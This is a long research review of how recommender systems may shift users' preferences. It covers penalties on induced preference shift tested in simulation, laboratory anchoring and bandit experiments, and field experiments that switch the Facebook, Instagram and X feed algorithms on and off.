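The penalized objective is engagement minus ν₁ times the first distance and ν₂ times the second. Collecting terms gives, for each step,

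(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) · (value now) + ν₁ · (value by initial tastes) + ν₂ · (value by natural tastes)

In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight. Penalizing distance therefore amounts to adding the ratings of three versions of the user: as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would have become under a random feed. Suppose a random feed would have left Denise with ratings of 7 for woodworking and 5 for boxing. Once her real tastes have flipped, a boxing video scores 9 + 3 + 5 = 17 and a woodworking video scores 4 + 8 + 7 = 19. The penalized app would show her woodworking, although she now prefers boxing by 9 to 4.

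The vote removes much of the app's incentive to flip her tastes, since the app can win over only one of the three voters. It is milder than the rule from Farquhar and colleagues, which ignores the changed person entirely. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the natural-preference term is based on the same idea as that rule.

### Simulated users with something to exploit

Carroll and colleagues tested everything on simulated users they designed themselves, so that they could check their estimates against the users' true preferences. Each taste and each item is a direction on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste. An item is worth 1 if it points the same way as the taste, 0 if it is at right angles, and −1 if it points the opposite way. The users start with tastes around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20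 degrees, and the items are spread evenly around the circle.

The simulation varies β around the circle to reward manipulation, with a low peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a high peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Users near 270 degrees pick what they like much more reliably, so a recommender gets more engagement from them. This builds Russell's conjecture that predictable users are more profitable into the simulation. An item at 270 degrees has a value of 1 to a user who has moved there, −0.77 to a user still at 130 degrees, and −0.98 to one who has drifted to 80 degrees.

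The users also needed a rule for changing their tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapted one from Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, an economic theory in which people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person choosing her next worldview evaluates what she expects to experience partly by the new worldview and partly by the one she holds now:

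(1 − λ) · (value by the new worldview) + λ · (value by the current worldview)

The weight λ measures how stubborn she is, and Bernheim and colleagues call a low λ "high mindset flexibility." The theory can explain sour grapes, for example, because someone who can't have a thing is better off with a worldview in which it was never worth having.

The simulated users can benefit from changing their tastes even though their λ of 0.9 suggests strong resistance to change. Suppose Denise expects nothing but boxing from now on. Each video is worth 3 to her if she keeps her January tastes and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6 if she adopts her September tastes. The high λ reduces the benefit of adapting from 6 points to 0.6, but adapting is still better because she expects boxing either way.

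In the original theory, a person's worldview also determines what she does, so stubbornness can stop her from changing it. *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two opposed worldviews. A person who holds both equally can take a compromise action worth 0, or convert to one side and take its favoured action, which is worth 1 by her new view but −1 by her present one. If λ is the weight she gives her present view, converting scores (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ. When λ is 0.9, the score is −0.8, so she stays as she is. Bernheim and colleagues had conjectured that people with low flexibility would end up with a single pure worldview, but Liu proved that they need not. A feed removes some of this protection, because the recommender supplies the options whatever the user believes.

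Another assumption gives the recommender more influence over the simulated users: they overestimate how much of the common content they will see again. To model this, Carroll and colleagues cube the share of each type of item in the current slate and rescale. Denise's September feed is 80 percent boxing, so she would expect future feeds to be more than 98 percent boxing. A single lopsided slate is therefore enough to make boxing tastes look much more convenient.

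### What the penalty changed

The first test gave the method perfect information. The recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers computed the scores from the true rules of preference change. They compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one trained by reinforcement learning, each with and without the penalty. The scores below are per-user totals averaged over 1,000 trajectories. The sums differ slightly from what the columns add up to because of rounding.

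| Value of the picked items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by moving users far from their initial tastes and gathering them in one region of the circle. Their eventual choices scored slightly below zero when judged by those initial tastes. They scored even lower when judged by users' natural tastes, because under a random feed users would have drifted the other way, towards 80 degrees. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly.

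The penalty largely stopped this. The long-horizon recommender's score by users' initial tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree. The myopic system may be a better comparison, because Carroll and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that most deployed recommenders optimize engagement only myopically. The myopic system's engagement was 5.71, so the loss relative to it is less than 8 percent.

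The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, which was not guaranteed. It can't also show that users are better off, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize this sum, with equal weights. The simulation contains no measure of users' welfare apart from the three scores. The other evidence is a set of plots in which tastes stay nearer to both baselines under the penalty, and the researchers judged by eye which shifts looked undesirable.

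In the last column, the penalized long-horizon recommender oddly scores higher by users' initial tastes (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28), so its "distance" from their initial preferences is −0.93. Carroll and colleagues say that they don't want a system that tries to keep people the same, and they combine several baselines partly to guard against this. In this experiment, the recommended items still suited users' initial tastes better, on average, than their current ones.

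The penalized myopic recommender's result is also puzzling, because it earned more engagement than the unpenalized one. A myopic system optimizes the penalized score one step at a time, and Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

### Replacing the true users with learned ones

A real platform would have to rely on the trained network. Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, trained the network on 7,500 of them, and used the rest to check it. The network predicted users' next preferences about as well as exact calculation from the true rules. It also reproduced, on average, how tastes drift under the random recommender, which was not in the training data in its pure form.

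Its training data had included something close, though. In half of the training trajectories, the recommender showed the random recommender's slate 80 percent of the time, and in the other half it chose at random among slates that each concentrated on one type of content. Logs from a commercial platform mostly record feeds that the company has tuned for engagement. Carroll and colleagues hope that such logs cover enough different recommenders for a network to generalize.

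A harder test was whether the network could score recommenders that behave quite differently from the ones in its training data. The table compares its estimates with the true scores for the two long-horizon systems:

| Value of the picked items | Unpenalized, true | Unpenalized, estimated | Penalized, true | Penalized, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
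| By initial tastes | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| By natural tastes | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The estimates rank the penalized system above the unpenalized one, as Carroll and colleagues emphasize. But they are least accurate for the manipulative system, where accuracy matters most. Both of its baseline scores are estimated to be positive when they are actually negative. An engineer reading only the estimates would also conclude that the penalty reduces engagement by 3 percent, when it actually reduces it by 30 percent. This is probably because the manipulative system moves users to parts of the circle that they rarely reach in the training data.

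The network's model of users worked better for training recommenders than for scoring them. A penalized recommender trained entirely on the modeled users had a sum of 15.52 when tested on the true users, close to the 16.05 of the recommender trained on the true users. An unpenalized recommender trained the same way had a sum of only 3.36. So an imperfect model of users was good enough to train a recommender to mostly avoid shifting their preferences, at least in a simulation this simple. Each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop.

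Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a wrong choice model, with peaks of β that differed from the true ones. The network's predictions stayed close to the exact calculation, though larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted users' picks less well. A platform can observe picks, so it could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. However, the wrong model in this test used the same formula as the true one with different numbers, and real people may not follow that formula at all.

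### What choices cannot reveal

In the formula, the odds between two items depend only on β multiplied by the difference in their values. A decisive person with mild preferences (β = 1 and a difference of 1) therefore chooses the same way as an indecisive person with strong preferences (β = 0.2 and a difference of 5). Adding two points to all of Denise's ratings would also leave her choices unchanged, even though it would mean she enjoyed everything more. The simulation avoids both problems by giving every taste the same length and supplying β.

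Even so, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices. They found that restricting the network's output to a mixture of bell-shaped curves around the circle was enough to recover the correct beliefs. They could confirm this only because they knew the true preferences.

If a choice model omits something that affects choices, the effect of the omitted factor can be mistaken for a preference shift. The formula has no term for satiation, for example, so if Denise skips a table-saw video after watching forty others, the network can fit the skip only by lowering its estimate of her taste for woodworking, and it will raise the estimate again when she comes back. The network might still predict her choices very well, so good predictions are weak evidence that the inferred tastes are right, especially when the network is flexible enough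 to learn almost any pattern of change.

Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses Netflix data, describes how hard it is to tell whether past choices cause later ones or whether both reflect lasting differences between people.

Carroll and colleagues consider avoiding this issue by predicting behaviour and penalizing changes in it, but that would give up the distinction between what a person does and what she values, which the method is meant to draw. They add that even their "preferences" only summarize what a user would choose at one moment, and may miss what she wants in the long run.

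### Other ways to write a user

The method might not work if people changed in some other way. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticize Carroll and colleagues for not discussing whether the chosen-preferences theory describes people who use recommenders. Curmei and colleagues instead start from three effects in the psychological literature and turn each into a rule for how preferences change.

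The first is mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. After each item v, preferences p move a fixed fraction γ of the way towards it:

p becomes p + γ(v − p)

Suppose Denise's January tastes, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.8 for woodworking and 0.3 for boxing, and γ is 0.1. After four boxing videos, she prefers boxing, 0.54 to 0.52. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people move away from items they dislike, but under mere exposure she would warm to boxing even if she had started out hating it. As evidence for the effect, Curmei and colleagues cite a review of 200 studies and an experiment in which each extra showing of a product's shape raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Most of this research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them.

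Hedonic adaptation works against lasting change, because people's satisfaction returns to a personal baseline whatever they see. In one of the studies that Curmei and colleagues review, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. The remaining effect is operant conditioning, in which a person's preferences move towards items that turn out better than she expects and away from those that turn out worse. In simulation, this made users' interests swing up and down. When a recommender always chose the predicted favourite, interest rose until expectations caught up, and then a small disappointment made it collapse into boredom. Curmei and colleagues found no report of such swings in the psychological literature, so they treat them as a prediction to test and a possible sign that their formula is wrong.

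Carroll and colleagues' natural baseline would mean very different things under these rules. Under pure hedonic adaptation, a user's tastes end up in the same place with any feed, so their distance from her natural preferences is always zero. Under mere exposure, a random feed pulls her tastes towards everything at once, and in Curmei and colleagues' simulations she ends up with only weak preferences. Scoring a feed by such weak preferences would give a recommender little guidance.

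The criticism applies more to the test than to the method, because the network does not need to know which rule its users follow. But Carroll and colleagues showed only that it can learn one rule, which they chose. An obvious next step would be to test it on users who follow each of the other rules. Curmei and colleagues have not tested their rules on data from a real recommender either.

Their paper also shows that ordinary metrics can fail to detect manipulation. They built a recommender that offers only items in the direction a user's tastes have just been moving. With users who respond to mere exposure, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and diversity of consumption. It did so by pushing their tastes around the space of items, as it was designed to, so a platform that tracked both metrics would have counted the pushing as an improvement.

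### Simulators since 2025

Most newer simulators were built for other questions, and their simulated users often have no tastes that could shift. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, start from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and regularly retrain the recommender on what the simulated shoppers buy. Each shopper takes some items from the recommended list and chooses the rest by a hand-written formula based on popularity, a bonus for rare items and random noise. Individual shoppers came to buy a wider range of things, while overall demand concentrated on fewer products. These results describe changes in purchases, and the formula does not separately represent changes in what a shopper values.

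Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) go further in this direction in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users pick one of 30 recommended items entirely at random and then give it a rating that averages 4. That is reasonable for testing whether corrections for popularity bias last, and they state that they are not studying changes in users' preferences.

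Other researchers now use language models to simulate users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a profile based on a real person's history, along with short-term and long-term memories that change as recommendations arrive. These users can develop new interests without anyone writing an equation for the change. But the language model and its prompts then determine how interests change, so researchers lack the known ground truth that Carroll and colleagues used to check their estimates. The survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) mentions simulators in which researchers model drifting interests by adjusting how fast a user's memory decays.

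These artificial users also appear to differ from people in ways that would matter here. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators that assign each user some tastes and, separately, a level of activity that should affect only how long she browses. The activity level also affected the preferences users expressed, which distorted the satisfaction scores used to evaluate recommenders. Such a fault could easily produce false positives in a method for detecting preference shifts.

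### From simulated to real users

Nobody appears to have applied Carroll and colleagues' estimator or penalty to real users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which Carroll co-wrote, still describes them as techniques one could try on recommenders. It also notes that almost all popular platforms keep their systems secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to establish manipulation.

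Researchers have fitted models of changing preferences to real records, but to keep recommendations accurate as people change. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) follows readers whose mix of books changes over time, including one who abruptly loses interest in children's books, and shows that its estimates of their tastes change along with the mix. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) observes that such work is mainly about shifts with causes outside the recommender.

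*MEMOIR* (2026) reports that preference drift is the dominant pattern in Amazon reviews of electronics and clothing. It measures drift by how much the categories of a person's purchases change from one period to the next. The typical person bought only new items in every period. Someone who buys a camera in May and a tripod in June would count as drifting, although her tastes may not have changed. The measure also does not separate induced from natural shifts.

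A platform could test part of the method now by training the network on logs from before a field experiment, predicting what people will pick under the new ranking, and comparing the predictions with what they do. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) already compares users simulated by language models with real experiments on food recommendations. It leaves lasting changes in preference to future work, but calls them especially important for simulators that train recommenders able to influence people over time. Carroll and colleagues suggest that correct predictions of behaviour would also give some confidence in the estimated preferences. The degree of confidence would depend on the choice model, which the experiment would test only through what people pick.

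## Laboratory experiments on ratings, willingness to pay and choice

Carroll and colleagues' estimator has to infer what people value from what they pick. In a laboratory, researchers can ask people directly and control exactly what a recommender shows them beforehand.

### The pull of a predicted rating

Many services show a predicted rating beside an item and later ask the user to rate it. If the two ratings match, the prediction may have been accurate, or it may have influenced her answer. Researchers can't separate these explanations using logs, because a good system predicts high ratings for things people will like anyway.

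In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues report three experiments in which they altered the predictions that participants saw. In two, participants watched a television programme and rated it immediately afterwards, having seen a number presented as the system's prediction for them. In the third, each participant rated a series of jokes, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings under different distortions. They randomly assigned who saw a raised number and who saw a lowered one, so the displayed number is the only systematic reason for the ratings to differ.

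Adomavicius and colleagues report in their 2022 review of this work that raising the displayed prediction by one star raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on a five-star scale, with similar results for films, television, songs and jokes. The effect was linear in the 2013 experiments, so a prediction that was off by twice as much moved ratings about twice as far.

Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring. In the classic studies, people guess at facts they don't know, and their uncertainty can explain why a number influences them. That explanation is weaker here, because participants had just finished watching. The researchers also described the system as more reliable to some participants than to others, according to an early version of the paper in *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* (2011). The size of the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they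 were not just moving towards any number they saw. They may have treated a trusted prediction as evidence about their own taste.

Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, used visual anchors instead of numbers and found a less symmetrical pattern. High anchors raised ratings, but low anchors made no difference compared with no anchor. Participants gave their ratings in an artificial slider task, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the straight-line relationship may not hold for every kind of display.

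These experiments show a change in reported taste, measured within minutes. A participant who saw a high number may have enjoyed the programme more, or may have enjoyed it no more but rated it a 4 instead of a 3.

### Paying for the extra star

One objection to laboratory ratings is that people have no reason to think hard about them, because no money is at stake. The same researchers therefore sold people songs in another three experiments, reported in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2017). The experiments included 169 college students in total, according to the researchers' own account, reposted by Low (2018). Participants named the price they would pay for each song, between 0 and 99 cents.

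In the first experiment, the star ratings were random, but participants believed the system had calculated them from their tastes. In the second, the researchers shifted a real system's predictions up or down. In both experiments, participants offered more for songs with more stars. Adomavicius and colleagues put the increase at almost 20 percent per star in their 2022 review, while the Carlson School of Management's page *Shawn Curley* puts it at 10 to 15 percent.

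The effect persisted in the third experiment, where participants had to listen to a sample before naming a price. This makes it less plausible that they were simply using ratings to make up for not knowing the songs, although a listener who has heard a song once still doesn't know how she will feel about it after many plays. The result also counts against participants merely repeating the number they were shown, because they saw ratings in stars and named prices in cents.

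The displayed rating changed how people spent money as well as what they reported. Nobody checked whether they still valued the songs more a week later.

### When polluted ratings become training data

The 2011 paper lists three harms if a system's predictions influence its users' ratings: the system learns from contaminated data, its accuracy looks better than it is, and someone can manipulate it by changing what it displays.

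Suppose Denise would give a boxing video 3 stars if she saw no prediction. The app predicts 4, and she moves 0.35 of the way towards it, giving the video 3.35. The prediction was wrong by a full star, but the platform records an error of only 0.65. (This assumes that a prediction equal to her own opinion would not have moved her.)

If the app uses that rating as its prediction for the next, very similar video, it predicts 3.35, she rates the video 3.12, and the original error nearly disappears. But if the app adds a star to every prediction to make its videos look more appealing, each inflated rating raises the next prediction. Her ratings then settle about 0.54 stars too high, compared with 0.35 after a single inflated prediction. Real systems pool many users' ratings and are much more complicated, and Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether the biases accumulate or correct themselves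 over time.

Removing the bias from ratings after they are collected is difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls this approach "very problematic", most likely because the bias differs between users and between items. Changing how predictions are displayed helps somewhat. For *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven designs. Showing predictions as graphics rather than numbers reduced the bias, but no design removed it.

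When the researchers showed people a list of top recommendations without predicted ratings, they found no discernible effect on how people later rated the items. Anchoring is therefore a limited explanation for the effects of a short-video feed, which normally plays the next video without showing a predicted score. If Denise's app increased her taste for boxing, it must have done so through something other than a displayed number.

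### Do preferences hold still for a bandit algorithm?

Repeated exposure may change what people enjoy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested whether it does so even within half an hour. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward each time. It has to balance trying unfamiliar arms against returning to those that have given high rewards. The standard theory assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. For a recommender, this means that a person's enjoyment of a genre doesn't depend on what she has already seen.

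The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from the 316 who passed attention checks. Each worker read 50 comics and rated every one from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, which served as the arms: a family strip, an office strip, a gag strip, a conservative artist's political cartoons and a liberal artist's political cartoons.

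To test the assumption, they gave two groups the same 50 comics in different orders. One group of 40 cycled through the five genres ten times. The other group of 38 read ten comics from one genre, then ten from the next. If preferences were fixed, each genre's average rating should be about the same in both groups. For genre k, the test statistic is

τ_k = (average rating of k when cycling) − (average rating of k when repeating)

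The researchers then shuffled people between the two groups 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

| Genre | τ_k | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | below 0.001 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| Family | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Gag | 0.13 | 0.275 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.694 |

After correction for multiple tests, three of the five differences were significant at the researchers' chosen 10 percent level. The averages also combine two groups with opposite results. People who read comics less than daily rated every genre 0.6 to 1.5 points higher when the genres alternated, while daily readers rated every genre 0.4 to 0.7 points higher when each came in a block.

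The split is tentative because each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people. Within each type of reader, ratings moved in the same direction for every genre, which could also happen if one small group contained more generous raters. The paper's confidence intervals don't fully account for this possibility, because they come from resampling individual ratings as if ratings from the same person were independent.

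Even if the result holds, it shows only that reported enjoyment depends on the comics people had already read. A reader who tires of political cartoons after eight in a row may like them as much as ever the next day, which would be temporary satiation rather than a change in taste. People may also have rated each comic relative to the last few they saw. The session lasted less than 30 minutes, with no follow-up, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reading 50 comics in one sitting may itself be boring.

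### Choosing a benchmark when enjoyment depends on history

The result still matters for how researchers compare algorithms. They usually score a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best single arm. This benchmark makes sense only if rewards are fixed.

Suppose Denise rates a woodworking video 8 if she has just watched boxing, but 5 if she has just watched woodworking. She rates boxing 7 after woodworking and 4 after boxing. Showing her only woodworking, the best single category, averages about 5 per video, while alternating averages 7.5. An algorithm that averages 6 is therefore 1.5 points short of the best possible policy, but it appears to beat that policy by a point if the benchmark is the best single category. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms with a benchmark that adapts as the person's enjoyment changes.

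They also compared several ways of choosing the comics, judging each by total ratings and by whether readers said at the end that the sequence had captured their preferences well.

| Who or what picked the genre | Average total rating (maximum 450) | Readers who said it captured their preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Try each genre briefly, then stick with the best | 324.5 | 77% |
| Favour genres with high or uncertain averages | 323.7 | 75% |
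| The reader | 319.4 | 81% |
| Fixed cycle | 316.5 | 78% |
| Draw at random from current estimates | 312.4 | 73% |
| Usually the best so far, sometimes a random genre | 307.6 | 80% |
| Fixed blocks of ten | 301.6 | 63% |

The two measures rank the methods differently. The method with the highest total was not the one whose readers felt best understood, and the method with the second-lowest total had the second-highest satisfaction. The top-scoring algorithm explored for only six comics and then showed a single genre for the remaining 44. This is surprising because it should have scored poorly if repetition bored everyone. But most of the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between readers, and the researchers describe this part of the study as exploratory.

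At the end, they also tested participants' memories. Participants recognized at least 90 percent of the comics they were asked about, but were much worse at remembering whether they had given a comic at least 5 points, with accuracy between 58 and 77 percent depending on the group. If people forget what they liked within half an hour, we should be cautious about asking Denise in September what she liked in January.

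### Liking songs for the sake of the next one

So far, we have assumed that people's responses at least aim to report what they enjoy. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people also use their responses to steer an algorithm. They distinguish a naive user, who responds to each recommendation in whatever way pays off most right now, from a strategic user, who maximizes the expected total

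U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Here Z_t is the recommendation at step t, B_t is her response, and U is how much she benefits. Her responses affect later recommendations, so she may accept a lower U now to get better songs later. Her behaviour should then depend on how she thinks the algorithm works, even if her tastes stay the same.

The researchers built a simple music player and analysed data from 657 people, each of whom listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the system would mainly learn from likes and dislikes, and others that it would mainly learn from listening time. They told a third group nothing about how it would learn. In fact, the player chose songs at random for everyone.

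People who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who thought listening time mattered. The group given no information fell in between. The researchers also told half of the participants at the outset that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.8 more likes and dislikes than the rest and skipped 3.1 more songs within the first five seconds, perhaps because they were sampling quickly to give the system more to learn from.

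Because participants were given instructions and songs at random, differences in taste can't explain these gaps. The experiment measured only a change in behaviour over five minutes. Some participants may have pressed the buttons more because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. We also can't tell from the counts whether people misrepresented their tastes, since someone who likes ten songs can honestly press the button for three of them or for all ten.

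A survey after the experiment found some evidence that participants misrepresented their tastes. One reported giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated to hear more punk. About 20 percent of participants clearly described steering the platforms they use in daily life, 42 percent said they did not, and the rest gave ambiguous answers.

This is a problem for anyone who infers tastes from logs. If an app announced that likes now counted for more, people would probably press "like" more often, and an analyst could mistake the increase for a change in their tastes.

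### Measuring preferences before the recommender appears

In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) avoided this problem by measuring people's preferences before showing them any recommendations. Participants stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to a coin flip between $10 and nothing. Someone who says $5 is neutral about risk, and someone who says less is averse to it. Schleef used this answer to calculate how much any other lottery should be worth to that person.

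Participants then chose from lists of ten lotteries, each with possible prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other imitated a platform with its own interests, and ranked each lottery by

(CE / 10)^(1 − ω) − EV / 10

where CE is the sure payment that the participant would value as much as the lottery, EV is the lottery's average payout, and ω measures her aversion to risk. This algorithm favours lotteries that she values highly but that cost the platform little.

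For example, ω is about 0.24 for someone who would accept $4 in place of the coin flip. One lottery always pays $5, and another pays $5 or $10 with equal probability. Anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer the second, and the algorithm that serves the participant ranks it higher. But the platform's formula gives about 0.09 to the first and 0.05 to the second, so it ranks the first higher.

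Schleef analysed the choices of 284 people, who each made ten with each algorithm. The platform's ranking reduced the average payout of the lotteries they chose by $0.70 and what those lotteries were worth to them by $0.57. People close to neutral about risk lost the most. Participants did adapt, taking the top-ranked lottery 45 percent of the time when the ranking served them but only 21 percent when it served the platform.

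Schleef's experiment comes close to applying the gap formula to real people. Schleef can put a dollar value on the harm because the preferences used for scoring were measured before the recommendations and the experimenter wrote both algorithms. But the design treats those preferences as fixed. Schleef did not measure attitudes to risk again at the end, so if the lists had made someone more cautious, that person's new choices would count as losses.

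The better algorithm's top lottery should always have been the participant's favourite, but people picked something else more than half the time. They may have made mistakes, or one question about a coin flip may have measured their preferences badly. If the question measured them badly, some of the $0.57 is measurement error.

Schleef then gave participants a dollar that they could keep or spend on improving their chances of getting a particular algorithm for ten more rounds. On average, they spent 14 cents on the one that served them. The amount a person offered was almost unrelated to how much she had gained from it. If people can't judge how much an algorithm helps them after trying both on simple lotteries, letting them choose between algorithms may not protect them much on a real platform.

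### What a single session leaves out

All of this evidence comes from single sessions. Adomavicius and colleagues suggest testing whether polluted ratings persist after a day, three days, a week or a month, and note that few researchers have done so. A researcher could bring participants back and ask them to rate the same songs without showing them any predictions. Some might repeat the ratings they remember, so it would also help to ask them to rate new songs of the same kind.

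Short sessions can overstate or understate a feed's long-term effect. An effect that appears within minutes may be gone the next day, so we can't multiply it by the number of days someone uses an app. A feed could also change people too slowly for a laboratory experiment to detect. In the earlier invented example, Denise's tastes changed after 20,000 videos, and 50 comics would be 0.25% of that number.

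The stakes were also small, since a song cost less than a dollar and the comics were free. People may rely more on a displayed rating when a mistake matters so little, though none of these experiments raised the stakes to test that. Participants were paid to stay, whereas someone who dislikes her feed can close the app. Liu and colleagues chose comics partly because most people have no strong feelings about them, unlike music, where they expected recommendations might have little effect. Half an hour of recommendations might therefore have even less effect on a taste someone has held for years.

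## Field experiments that switch feed algorithms on and off

Several large experiments on social media platforms have tested whether weeks or months with a different feed change people's political opinions. In the simplest design, researchers switch people from the platform's ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, and check whether their opinions change.

### Switching the algorithm off at Meta

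*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election with Meta, which owns both. The researchers moved a random share of consenting users to chronological feeds and followed them for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends.

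The researchers found no significant change in participants' political knowledge, in how far apart they stood on issues, or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who worked on the project, drew a narrower conclusion. He said that some proposed fixes may be less promising than people had hoped, according to Just Security's *The Meta Studies*.

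Nyhan's conclusion follows from the experiment, but Clegg's also requires assuming that any effect the algorithm has on people wears off within three months of its removal. If someone stops taking French lessons and still speaks French three months later, that doesn't show the lessons taught her nothing. Andy Guess himself raised a similar point in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), an interview about the results. Some participants had used these platforms for more than a decade before the researchers changed their feeds.

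### Switching it on as well

To test that assumption, researchers need people who are not already using the algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found such people on X for their study *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological "Following" tab and a "For you" tab, where an algorithm ranks posts and includes some from accounts the user doesn't follow. Of the 4,965 active US users in the study, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one.

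The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to keep using it. Comparing people who switched feeds with people who stayed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

The table shows both effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

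| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

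A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the median opinion to a position more conservative than about 55 percent of people. On individual questions, the algorithm made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, though the sample is too small to test this reliably.

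If people's opinions depended only on their current feed, switching the algorithm off should have moved the index by about −0.12. The measured effect was slightly positive, and its p-value implies a 95 percent range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. The switch-off experiment was large enough to find an effect, since it had three times as many participants as the other. If each switch undoes the other, the two effects should also add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, almost three standard errors away from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry.

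Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarization. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from the University of St. Gallen, one author's university, suggests that opinions on current issues are easier to shift than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

The experiment has two common weaknesses. About 18 percent of people who completed the first survey did not complete the second, and those told to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those told to stay. The evidence that participants used their assigned feed is also mostly self-reported, with 85 percent saying they had mostly or always done so. Gauthier and colleagues checked both problems and found that neither changed the main results.

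### How the effect could outlast the algorithm

Their explanation for the asymmetry starts with the posts people saw. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts from political activists were 27 percent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organizations were 58 percent less common. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3 percent more common.

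People then followed some of the accounts they had discovered. At the end of the study, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase in following activists came entirely from conservative activists.

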